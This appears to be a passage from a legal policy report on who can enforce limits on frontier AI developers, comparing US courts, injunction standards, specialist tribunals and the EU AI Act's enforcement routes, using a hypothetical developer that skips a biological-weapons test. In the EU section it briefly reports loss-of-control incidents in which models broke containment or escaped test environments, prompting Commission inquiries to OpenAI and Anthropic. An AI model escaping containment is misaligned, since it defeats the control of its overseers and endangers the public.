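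That division suits some AI decisions better than others. Whether Tarn ran a required test is a question of fact, and a president's opinion of Tarn should not affect the answer. Whether society should accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster in return for faster medical research is a political choice, and experts have no special right to make it for everyone else. If a law required an independent body to decide whether a model was "safe enough", that body would be making the political choice. The argument for independence is much stronger if the legislature sets the tests and thresholds first.

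An independent body can also neglect its duties, and nobody can dismiss it for that either. European law partly deals with this by letting people take a data protection authority to court if it doesn't handle their complaint or doesn't tell them within three months how it is progressing. The authority needn't fine every breach it finds, but it has to answer the person who complained, whereas the Midas Project got no answer from California.

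## Would a specialist tribunal judge AI limits better than ordinary courts?

Even an enforcer whom nobody can dismiss has to bring the case over Tarn's skipped test before someone who can decide it. In the United States, that would normally be a judge who also hears drug trials and contract disputes and may never have seen a test for biological weapons risk. A panel of specialists would understand the test sooner, but it might not decide the case any faster, and its members might have worked for Tarn.

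### How long would a court take?

In the year to June 2026, the median federal civil case ended 6.9 months after filing, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). For cases that went to trial, the median wait for trial was 33.7 months. In the Washington court that would review emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, the wait was 66.4 months. It was 29.9 months in Northern California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, according to U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts* (2026).

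The 6.9-month median is not very reliable. A year earlier it was 22.5 months, probably because courts had just cleared a large batch of old cases. The median also includes suits that the parties dropped or settled. Only 1,462 of the 355,243 cases that ended in the year to September 2025 got as far as a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* (2025).

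AI development moves on a different timescale. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because developers would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. Since early 2024, the top model on Epoch's capabilities index has held its lead for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

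| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Median lead of the top AI model | About 7 weeks |
| Longest training run that makes economic sense | About 9 months |
| Median federal civil case, from filing to end | 6.9 months |
| Median wait for a civil trial in the fastest federal court of 2025 | 16.4 months |
| Median wait for a civil trial nationally | 33.7 months |

Tata (2026) reports in *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them* that the fastest court was in Southern Florida. If a suit against Tarn took the national median time to go from filing to trial, the lead would change hands about 20 times in that period. The judgment could still punish Tarn and warn other developers, but it would come far too late to keep an untested model away from the public.

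The best time to stop a model is after training and before release. Weeks or months often pass between the two, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders usually don't know the model exists during that time, so only an employee, an inspector or a regulator could act then.

### Stopping a model before the trial

A judge can act within days by granting a **preliminary injunction**, an order that lasts until the case ends. The federal test comes from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), in which environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off Southern California because the noise can injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a claimant must show four things:

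- she is likely to win the case
- she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardships favours her
- the order is in the public interest.

A mere possibility of harm is not enough. The Court lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged because it thought realistic training mattered more than the possible injury to whales. It did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law.

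Suppose a federal statute requires Tarn's test, and skipping it adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a pandemic. The US Attorney General asks for a preliminary injunction and shows that the test is missing. Tarn answers that a 1 in 2,000 chance doesn't make harm "likely". A judge who multiplied the chance by the number of deaths would probably stop the model, because Tarn would lose only two months of sales. But *Winter* makes likely harm a separate requirement, and the federal appeals court for the western states still applies it even when the hardships sharply favor the claimant. This standard for injunctions therefore works badly for improbable but enormous disasters.

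Government lawyers aren't automatically exempt from the ordinary test for an injunction. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board had to meet that test because Congress hadn't clearly replaced it. California's courts are easier on public enforcers. If a law expressly provides for injunctions and the government will probably win, they presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, who can try to prove otherwise. SB 53's safety penalties come with no such provision. Adding one would give the state attorney general express authority to seek injunctions, and the benefit of that presumption when the state will probably win.

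Congress can also take the choice away from the judge. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had nearly finished a dam that would destroy the only known habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. Congress had already spent more than $100 million on the dam. The Endangered Species Act required agencies to make sure their projects did not wipe out a protected species, with no exception for projects that were almost complete. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that judges had to stop the dam and could not weigh its cost against the value of the fish.

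Few statutes require a judge to halt every violation. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Supreme Court let the Navy keep dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico while it applied for the pollution permit it should already have had. The Clean Water Act clearly required the permit, but the Court found that the Act didn't oblige a judge to stop every unpermitted discharge at once. A drafter who wants Tarn's model off the market until the test is done should therefore write that the court "shall" suspend the release and may not consider lost sales.

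Congress may override such a rule the first time it produces an unpopular result. It exempted the Tellico Dam from the Endangered Species Act by name in 1979, and the Tennessee Valley Authority finished the dam that year. Millions of customers would miss a popular AI model much sooner than they would have missed the dam.

### What could a judge order, and who would check?

A judge who decides against Tarn has several kinds of order to choose from.

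| Order | How to check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | Electricity use, chip logs and cloud bills | Tarn says the computers are training a different model |
| Run the test before release | The laboratory's report, with a digital fingerprint of the tested model | Tarn changes the model after the test |
| Admit an outside monitor | The monitor reports to the judge | Tarn contests every request for access |
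| Delete the model | A sworn statement, a search of storage and interviews with engineers | Somebody keeps a copy, or has already trained another model on its answers |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the model's file. Changing any of the weights changes the code, so the judge could compare codes to tell whether the released model is the one that was tested, without knowing how it works. That makes a testing order the easiest to check. An order to halt training is harder to check because a meter shows that the machines are running but little about what they are doing.

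Courts have used technical monitors on software companies before. The 2002 judgment that settled the federal antitrust case against Microsoft set up a committee of three software experts. Microsoft chose one, the government plaintiffs chose another, and those two chose the third. They could read the company's source code and interview its staff at Microsoft's expense, but had to keep what they learned confidential. The judgment barred the experts from testifying and kept their findings out of court, so the government would have had to prove any breach with other evidence. An order against Tarn should let the judge read any technical monitors' reports.

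The Federal Trade Commission has obtained orders to delete models. It accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of using customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete the models it had built with those pictures and swear that it had done so. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar term in 2022 over data from children and paid $1.5 million. Both companies agreed to these orders, so they are weak evidence of whether a judge would impose deletion on a developer that had spent $1 billion on training and contested the order. Deletion would also be excessive for Tarn, because laboratory tests may show that its model is harmless. Deletion is better suited to violations of a ban, where the developer should never have trained the model.

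### Nuclear licensing boards

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds hearings on disputed licences before boards of three judges, usually one lawyer and two scientists or engineers. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) suggest nuclear licensing, aircraft certification and drug approval as models for approving frontier AI, but they warn that agency procedure may be too slow for it.

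Neighbours can take part in these hearings if they file in time, normally within 60 days of the published notice. In reactor cases, the boards presume that anyone living within 50 miles has a sufficient interest. A neighbour must also state a specific objection, support it with facts or expert opinion, and show a real dispute about something that matters to the licence. A general fear of nuclear power would fail this test, but an engineer's explanation that the cooling pump was tested at the wrong pressure might pass.

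Objectors do occasionally win. In January 1984 a board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it had no confidence in the quality checks on some contractors' work. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the original board approved the plant later that year. The refusal still forced the owner to reinspect work that might otherwise have gone unexamined.

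The hearings have been slow. President Trump ordered the NRC to finish licensing within 12 to 18 months, but the NRC says its disputed cases have historically taken much longer. In March 2026 it proposed new rules under which disputed cases would generally take 8 to 14 months, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*. The NRC explains that the legal and technical judges would stay, but the parties would have to give each other less evidence. That saves time but disadvantages the neighbours, since the company already has its own documents. The final rule was planned for 20 October, according to a September timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

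Once a plant has its licence, the public's position is much weaker. Anyone, wherever they live, can petition the NRC to suspend a licence or take other enforcement action. In slides on these petitions, the NRC (2018) counted 95 that it had granted at least in part and 51 that it had denied while still taking some action. It said that 35% of petitions led to new action by its staff.

Action on a petition can mean just an extra inspection or a request for information. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that the agency had issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. The NRC's targets allowed up to 255 days for a petition, plus a comment period.

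A petitioner who loses before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has almost no recourse. The Fourth Circuit confirmed in *Wells Eddleman v. Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n* (1987) that she has no right to a hearing, and the NRC says its commissioners will not consider a request to review the decision. When a group challenged a refusal over the closed San Onofre plant in California, a federal appeals court dismissed the case under the presumption from *Heckler v. Chaney*, according to FindLaw's *Public Watchdogs v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

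### A court that hears secrets

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves spying inside the United States on suspected agents of foreign powers. The Chief Justice chooses its 11 judges from the ordinary federal trial courts, for terms of up to seven years. They have no special training in intelligence, but they have life tenure, so the president can't dismiss them.

The government usually appears alone, because telling a suspected spy about the hearing would defeat its purpose. In 2017 the court dealt with 1,614 applications. It refused 26 outright, refused 50 in part, changed 391 and approved the rest, about 71%, unchanged. Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it rarely refuses. The changes suggest that the judges read the applications closely, but that doesn't help if the facts in them are wrong.

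In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Investigators had left out information that weakened their case, and nobody in the courtroom had any reason to look for it. The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. Four had no supporting file he could check, and he found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all the other 25.

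Congress had tried to correct this imbalance in 2015. The court must now keep a list of at least five outsiders eligible for security clearances, and normally has to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law. They can argue for privacy and explain technology, but they don't represent the target and can't appeal on their own. The court appointed none for the Page applications, which seemed to raise questions of fact rather than law.

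### Judges sitting with economists

Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal hears appeals against the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers, cartels and monopolies. It sits in panels of three, each led by a judge or senior lawyer. The other two members are often economists, accountants or people with business experience. In appeals against fines for anti-competitive conduct, the panel can decide the facts again and replace the authority's decision with its own.

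It used that power against the drug companies Pfizer and Flynn, which had sharply raised the price of an epilepsy medicine. The authority fined them almost £90 million in 2016. In 2018 the tribunal overturned the authority's finding that the prices were unlawful, and the authority reached a new decision in 2022. In November 2024 the tribunal found errors in that decision too, but it worked through the economics itself, concluded that the companies had broken the law, and imposed fines of nearly £70 million. An ordinary court would more likely have sent the case back a second time, though even with the tribunal deciding it, the case took eight years from the first fine.

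The tribunal can move much faster when it has to meet a deadline. The authority blocked Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in April 2023. Microsoft appealed in late May, and the tribunal set the hearing for 28 July, about nine weeks later. The companies then changed the deal, so the case never tested whether the tribunal could produce a sound judgment at that speed.

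It also handles secrets without shutting out one side. Named lawyers and experts can join a "confidentiality ring" and read a competitor's documents if they promise not to show them to their own client. That would work for most of Tarn's records. For prompts that draw weapons advice from a model, a court might want a smaller ring whose members all have security clearance.

### What the US Constitution allows

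Congress could not simply copy the British tribunal's power to fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused a hedge fund manager of fraud, decided the case in-house and fined him. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had a right to a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy mattered most, because courts have historically treated penalties meant to punish as a matter for juries. The Court also found that the claim closely resembled common-law fraud.

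Tarn could rely on *Jarkesy* if the tribunal fined it for falsely announcing that the test took place. It is less clear whether Tarn could do so if the fine were for skipping the test. In 1977 the Court let a federal agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, because Congress had created a duty unknown to the old common law. *Jarkesy* narrowed that ruling without overruling it. A duty to test AI models for biological weapons risk is certainly new, though Tarn would compare it to ordinary negligence.

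On 4 June 2026 the Court allowed a way round the problem. The Federal Communications Commission had fined AT&T about $57 million over its handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the system 8–1 because the fine did not bind AT&T. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* notes that the Court relied partly on the statute's explicit provision for that jury trial.

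An AI tribunal could therefore announce a fine, but Tarn could wait for the trial. That wait would be nearly three years at the national median, and the Justice Department might never sue. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could let an agency bring such suits itself, and that it could let companies choose between the agency's judges and a jury. Given that choice, Tarn would pick whichever it expected to be more lenient or slower.

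*Jarkesy* matters much less for orders to test or withdraw a model, since judges have traditionally made such orders without a jury. These orders are also the most likely to prevent harm. A legislature could sensibly give a tribunal power over releases and leave fines to a court.

Ordinary courts, not the tribunal, would have the last word on what the statute means. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, judges were required to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Caputo recalls that Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote *Chevron*, once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and required judges to decide such questions of law themselves.

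Courts can still defer on facts. If an AI tribunal found that Tarn's three easy questions could not have detected a dangerous model, a court would normally accept that finding if the evidence reasonably supported it. But if Tarn argued that three questions were still a "test" under the act, a judge would decide what the word meant. Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by defining the test in the statute, or by expressly letting the tribunal set the standard. Caputo argues that the Court's recent rulings make government easier to hold to account but less able to handle technical problems. The second effect would do serious harm to an AI statute full of undefined technical words.

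### What would an AI tribunal look like?

Nuclear boards are the best template for a law that requires approval before release, as the proposed superintelligence ban would. Technical judges could examine the missing test before Tarn released the model. The rule on neighbours would need replacing, because the nurse in Fresno is as exposed as somebody who lives beside Tarn's data centre. A board could instead admit anyone with a specific objection and a qualified expert to support it. The system would be weak after approval, because if Tarn skipped a later test, the public could only send petitions, which the agency can refuse without a hearing.

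An AI tribunal could borrow the surveillance court's judges and its use of outsiders with security clearances. Life tenure would keep the president from firing the judges, a protection that members of an AI commission can no longer be sure of under US law. But the hearing would be one-sided whenever the government and the developer wanted the same outcome. If the Pentagon wanted Tarn's model quickly and Tarn wanted to sell it, both would tell the judge that the model was safe, and nobody would represent the people at risk. The court should have to appoint an outside advocate in every such case, with a right to see the test results and to appeal.

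A panel like the Competition Appeal Tribunal's would suit disputes over whether a test was good enough. The model clause for citizen suits leaves these disputes out because a generalist judge would struggle with them. A judge sitting with a biologist and a machine learning researcher could question both sides' experts properly. In the United States, the biologist and the researcher could vote on an ordinary federal court only if they were appointed as judges for life, but a judge could appoint them as neutral experts and decide the case herself. Cases could still be slow, because Tarn can afford to argue about test design for years. A 30-day limit, with the model off the market until the panel rules, would discourage Tarn from prolonging the dispute.

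All of these bodies would need experts, and most people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. A panel of five would also see the same few companies repeatedly. In 1910 Congress created a small specialist court for railway regulation, the Commerce Court, which soon had a reputation for siding with the railways. In January 1913 the Senate removed one of its five judges, Robert Archbald, for seeking business favours from companies with cases before him. Congress abolished the court the same year.

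The experts could also be biased against developers if most of them came from groups that want AI development to stop. Choosing the experts for each case by lot from a pool of 50 or more would make it harder for either side to influence the tribunal. So would banning experts from holding shares in a developer, or from working for one for two years after a case. Experts would then give up a lot of money to serve, and a tribunal that paid ordinary government salaries might not find 50 willing experts.

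## Who can enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI?

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, is the only public body that can fine a frontier developer or order its model off the market under the EU AI Act's rules for such models. If the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking those rules, it would have had to persuade the Commission to act, and the Commission wouldn't have had to answer the complaint.

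These rules apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for a broad class that includes frontier models. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. If a model may pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training exceeds 10^25 operations, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Tarn, which broke only its own promise in California, would probably have broken the law in Europe whatever its framework said. The Act doesn't list particular tests, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, lists biological weapons among the risks to assess.

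### One enforcer for 27 countries

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the duties of providers of general-purpose models. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. A national authority can ask the Commission to use them but can't use them itself. National authorities and the Commission do, however, share enforcement of the Act as a whole, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a hybrid model.

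Giving the Commission sole power to enforce these rules makes practical sense, because a handful of companies sell the same models in all 27 member states, and 27 authorities would be competing for the same few experts. But it removes a safeguard found in data protection law, which let Italy's authority act against ChatGPT in 2023 without waiting for any other country. If the Commission hesitates over Tarn, national authorities have to wait.

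The division is also less clear for AI agents. An agent is usually an AI system built on a general-purpose model, so a national authority, the AI Office or both might be responsible for handling a failure. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that this could delay intervention.

The Commission has been able to use its powers since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require the provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. These powers mostly build on one another. For instance, the Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient, though it can also evaluate one to investigate a systemic risk.

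The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Tarn, the maximum is $1.95 billion. A provider risks the same maximum if it ignores a request for information, answers misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Tarn would therefore risk a fine of up to $1.95 billion if it hid evidence of the skipped test.

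### Enforcement up to December 2026

By early December the Commission had asked many questions but had not announced a fine, a restriction on any model or a compulsory evaluation.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The enforcement powers take effect |
| Late August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information, to more than 30 companies |
| 11 September | A spokesman says that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases |
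| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on the loss-of-control incidents, and the Commission names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of its requests |
| From mid-October | The AI Office questions both companies about the incidents, using questions from the panel |
| 23 November | The AI Office briefs the panel on its first enforcement actions |

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, announced them. Mätzler is probably right, since his firm represents providers and saw the process from their side. Virkkunen said about 10 companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć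 nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, but Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30.

The later requests were more specific and required OpenAI and Anthropic to list every case in which a model broke containment, say whether each one affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Requests for information come before any formal investigation, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) explains, though the press has described these requests as an investigation.

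A formal case over the July attack could fail because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament complained in September that this leaves Europeans exposed to "dangerous experiments", according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official replied that the Act starts to apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The official's reading protects the public better, but the exclusion contains no exception for escapes, and OpenAI could ask the EU's courts to reject that reading. Tarn couldn't rely on the exclusion, because it released its model.

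Legal powers may not be enough to get access to a model, either. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test Anthropic's Mythos model, which the US government had largely kept from foreign users. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models.

Civil society groups worry about the Commission's priorities as well as its speed. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should cover fundamental rights as well as cyberattacks (as quoted in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026)). No one outside the Commission, including these groups, can make it open a case.

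### What outsiders can do

The Act gives outsiders four ways to raise a breach. Three of them lead, directly or indirectly, to the Commission, but the Act does not require the Commission to take action or reply in any of those three.

| Route | Who can use it | Must the Commission act? | Must it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | No | Not under the Act |
| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Companies that build AI systems on the model | No | Not under the Act |
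| General complaint (Article 85) | Anyone, through a national authority | No | No |
| Representative action (Article 110) | Approved consumer bodies, in a national court | It has no role | It has no role, but the court must rule |

The scientific panel has the most influence. Its 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its powers, but is not required to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, so it could try to confirm a suspicion about Tarn before sending an alert. The Commission would find it embarrassing to ignore an alert from eminent scientists, especially if the model later caused harm.

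A downstream provider is a company that integrates someone else's model into its own AI system. A firm in Lyon that built a medical app on Tarn's model could file a complaint under Article 89, setting out the facts and the provisions it thinks Tarn broke. According to Mondaq, such a complaint can give the AI Office a factual basis for opening an inquiry. A hospital that merely used the app would have no such right, although its patients might bear the consequences. The Lyon firm may hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't easily replace.

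Suppose a nurse at that hospital hears about the skipped test. Under Article 85, she can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products without showing any injury. The authority must take her complaint into account in its own supervision, which doesn't cover Tarn's duties as a model provider. It can pass the matter to the European Commission.

According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the AI Office has also opened its own complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, both with confidentiality measures. The tools save the nurse a step, but she still has no right to a decision.

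Consumer bodies have a stronger right, because they can go to court themselves. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws covered by Directive 2020/1828, which lets approved organisations sue on consumers' behalf. An organisation can get an injunction if the breach "may harm" the collective interests of consumers, without proving that anybody has suffered a loss or that the company was careless. This standard is much easier to meet than the one in American federal courts, which require imminent personal injury.

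Tarn would argue that the evaluation duty protects the public rather than consumers, because a pandemic harms people whether or not they ever bought Tarn's product. This argument seems weak, since a product that endangers everybody endangers consumers too. Tarn's more serious argument would be that Article 88 leaves enforcement to the Commission alone.

### Could anyone sue the Commission?

If the Commission ignored Tarn, the nurse might try to sue the Commission in the EU's General Court under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers an institution's failure to act. She would first have to call on the Commission to act. If it said nothing for two months, she would have two more months to sue. But the Commission can end that case by sending a letter that says it has decided not to pursue Tarn, because it only has to state a position.

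She would then need Article 263, which lets people challenge an institution's decisions within about two months. She can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to her. If the Commission refuses to act, she can challenge the refusal only if she could have challenged the decision she wanted it to make, such as an order against Tarn.

The Court of Justice defined individual concern in *Plaumann v Commission* (1963). Germany wanted to cut its duty on imported clementines from 13% to 10%, the Commission refused, and Plaumann, a clementine importer, sued. The Court held that a decision is of individual concern to a claimant only if it affects the claimant because of attributes peculiar to them or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Plaumann lost because anyone could start importing clementines.

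This test is much harder to meet for people who face a shared danger than for importers. In the *Carvalho* case, ten families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji and an association of young Sami argued that the EU's targets for cutting greenhouse gases were too weak. They described particular harms, including drought on their farms and shrinking reindeer pastures. The General Court dismissed the case in 2019, and the Court of Justice upheld the dismissal in 2021. The judges reasoned that climate change affects everyone in some way, and that differences in how it affects people don't single anyone out. The claimants also argued that the targets violated their fundamental rights, but that didn't give them standing either.

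Advocate General Francis Jacobs, an adviser to the Court, pointed out in 2002 that under *Plaumann*, the more people a measure harms, the less likely it is that anyone can challenge it. He proposed asking instead whether the measure had a substantial adverse effect on the claimant. The Court refused to change the test. The nurse in Lyon would clearly fail it, just as the nurse in Fresno would clearly fail the American test.

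The firm with the medical app has a slightly better case, because Article 89 specifically gives companies like it a right to complain. In competition law, the Commission must give reasons when it rejects a complaint from someone with a legitimate interest, and the complainant can challenge the rejection in court. The firm could argue that its right to complain would be empty without the same protection. But the AI Act, unlike the competition rules, doesn't expressly provide for it.

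Governments and the European Parliament don't have to meet the *Plaumann* test. In October 2021 Parliament sued the Commission for failing to use a law that lets the EU withhold money from member states that undermine the rule of law. The Commission opened a case against Hungary the following April, and Parliament dropped its suit. If France brought a similar case over Tarn, it would have standing but would probably lose. An institution can be liable for inaction only if it had a duty to act, and the AI Act almost always says that the Commission "may" use its powers.

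A provider has none of these problems. A fine is addressed to it, so it can always sue. The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under the Act, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Tarn could also ask a judge to suspend an order to withdraw its model while the case continued. A rich company can pursue such a case for years. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009 for abusing its position in the market for computer chips, and Intel finally got that fine annulled in October 2024.

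The Commission therefore has to defend strict decisions in court but hardly ever lenient ones. It also has a reason to be lenient, because it negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Even so, in July it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the power of large online platforms, as etailment notes.

### Suing the developer in a national court

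An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a claimant may be able to rely on it in a national court without involving the Commission. The leading case is *Muñoz* (2002). Muñoz sold a grape variety called Superior Seedless in Britain, and a competitor sold grapes under other names in breach of EU labelling rules. Muñoz complained to the official inspectorate, but it did nothing, and Muñoz then sued the competitor. The Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to enforce the labelling rules in a civil court. It saw such suits as a supplement to the work of public authorities.

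Later rulings have extended similar reasoning to safety and environmental rules. In 2023 the Court held that EU rules on approving new cars also protect individual buyers, who must be able to claim compensation if the manufacturer fitted an illegal device that weakened the emission controls. A developer that tested its model properly might cite *Muñoz* against Tarn because, like Muñoz, it would be a competitor harmed by a breach.

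Tarn would answer that the AI Act's word "exclusive" rules this out. The claimant's best reply is that Article 88 divides work between public authorities and doesn't mention courts. The Commission is the sole public enforcer of the Digital Markets Act, yet in August 2025 a court in Mainz applied that act against Google in a suit by a German email company. However, the Digital Markets Act contains rules on how national courts and the Commission should avoid contradicting each other, and the AI Act has no similar provision for general-purpose models. A judge might conclude that the AI Act's drafters didn't expect such suits.

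The Commission sees some role for courts. A ban on AI systems that create non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission said people could complain to the authorities or enforce the rules directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But the AI Office shares enforcement of that ban with national authorities, so the statement doesn't settle what "exclusive" means for Tarn's duties.

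EU law on government subsidies suggests a sensible compromise. Only the Commission may decide whether a subsidy is acceptable, but a national court can order a company to repay one that the government never submitted for approval. Similarly, a national court could decide whether Tarn carried out an evaluation and leave the Commission to judge its quality. A court could also enforce the duty to publish a training summary, but the duty to "mitigate" systemic risks is probably too vague.

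Even then, the nurse would need a claim under her own country's law. In *Muñoz*, the Court protected a competitor with a commercial interest, and it has never said that every resident can enforce every regulation.

She would have a clearer claim if she were injured. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered, so the skipped evaluation could help her prove her case. She could claim for death, injury or damage to private property, but a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't claim at all. The EU has dropped a separate directive on AI liability, and the four members of Parliament regard that decision as a serious loss.

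### Data protection offers a second model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives individuals much more power to enforce its rules than the AI Act does. A person who thinks a company has misused her data can complain to a regulator, sue the regulator if it ignores her or rejects the complaint, and sue the company directly. Nonprofits can do all this on her behalf. Where national law allows it, a consumer group can sue without naming a victim, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2022.

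The best-known of these groups is noyb, an Austrian nonprofit whose name stands for "none of your business". Its founder, Max Schrems, began complaining about Facebook when he was a law student. The table shows four cases that he or noyb started, one jointly with a French group.

| Company | Complaint | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2018 | €50 million fine in France, January 2019 | 8 months |
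| Spotify | January 2019 | Fine of about €5 million in Sweden, June 2023 | Over 4 years |
| Meta (personalised advertising) | May 2018 | €390 million in fines in Ireland, January 2023 | Over 4½ years |
| Meta (transfers of data to the US) | June 2013 | €1.2 billion fine in Ireland, May 2023 | Almost 10 years |

Two of these outcomes needed pressure on the regulator. In the Spotify case, noyb sued the Swedish authority for inaction and won in November 2022, seven months before the fine. In the advertising case, Ireland's regulator was willing to accept Meta's main legal argument until a board of European regulators overruled it.

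Most complaints end very differently from these noyb successes. By January 2025 regulators had imposed about €5.9 billion in fines, according to the law firm DLA Piper. But noyb calculated from official figures that 1.3% of regulators' cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. That figure may make regulators look worse than they are, since many complaints are minor, mistaken or easy to resolve. The Court of Justice has also held that a regulator needn't fine every breach, although judges can fully review its decision on a complaint.

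From April 2027, a new regulation will set deadlines for regulators in cross-border cases, generally 12 to 15 months with a possible one-year extension for complex ones. Tarn's two-month lead would end well before these deadlines.

Someone suing for compensation must show that a breach harmed them, but the harm needn't be serious. The Court of Justice held this in 2023, in the case of an Austrian man who claimed €1,000 because he was upset that the postal service had guessed his political views. Later that year, in a case about data that hackers had stolen from Bulgaria's tax agency, the court held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm. An American federal court would have been far more sceptical of a claim based on such fear.

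### Should the AI Act copy it?

The GDPR already applies to frontier developers when a model harms an identifiable person. In March 2025, noyb complained about OpenAI on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. He knew what had happened and could prove it with a screenshot. By contrast, Tarn's skipped test involves no false statement about anyone and leaves no evidence on a user's screen.

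Compensation for fear would be a mistake here because everyone in the EU could claim it. Damages on the Illinois model have the same problem. A right to sue the company for an injunction makes more sense, provided that it covers steps the company has failed to take and is given to consumer bodies with the staff to investigate.

The right to an answer would be the most useful part of data protection law to copy. Data regulators struggle partly because they receive complaints about every kind of business. The AI Office supervises far fewer providers, and if 10,000 people complained about the same escape, it could publish one reasoned decision for all of them. Having a single enforcer also avoids the disputes between regulators that slowed the Meta cases.

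Copying the right to sue the regulator is harder, because *Plaumann* is an interpretation of a treaty and ordinary legislation can't change it. In environmental law, the EU's Aarhus Regulation provides a way round this. An environmental group can ask the Commission to review its own decision or omission. The Commission must send a reasoned reply, which the group can then challenge in court because the reply is addressed to it. Since 2023, members of the public have also been able to make such a request if at least 4,000 people from five or more member states support it.

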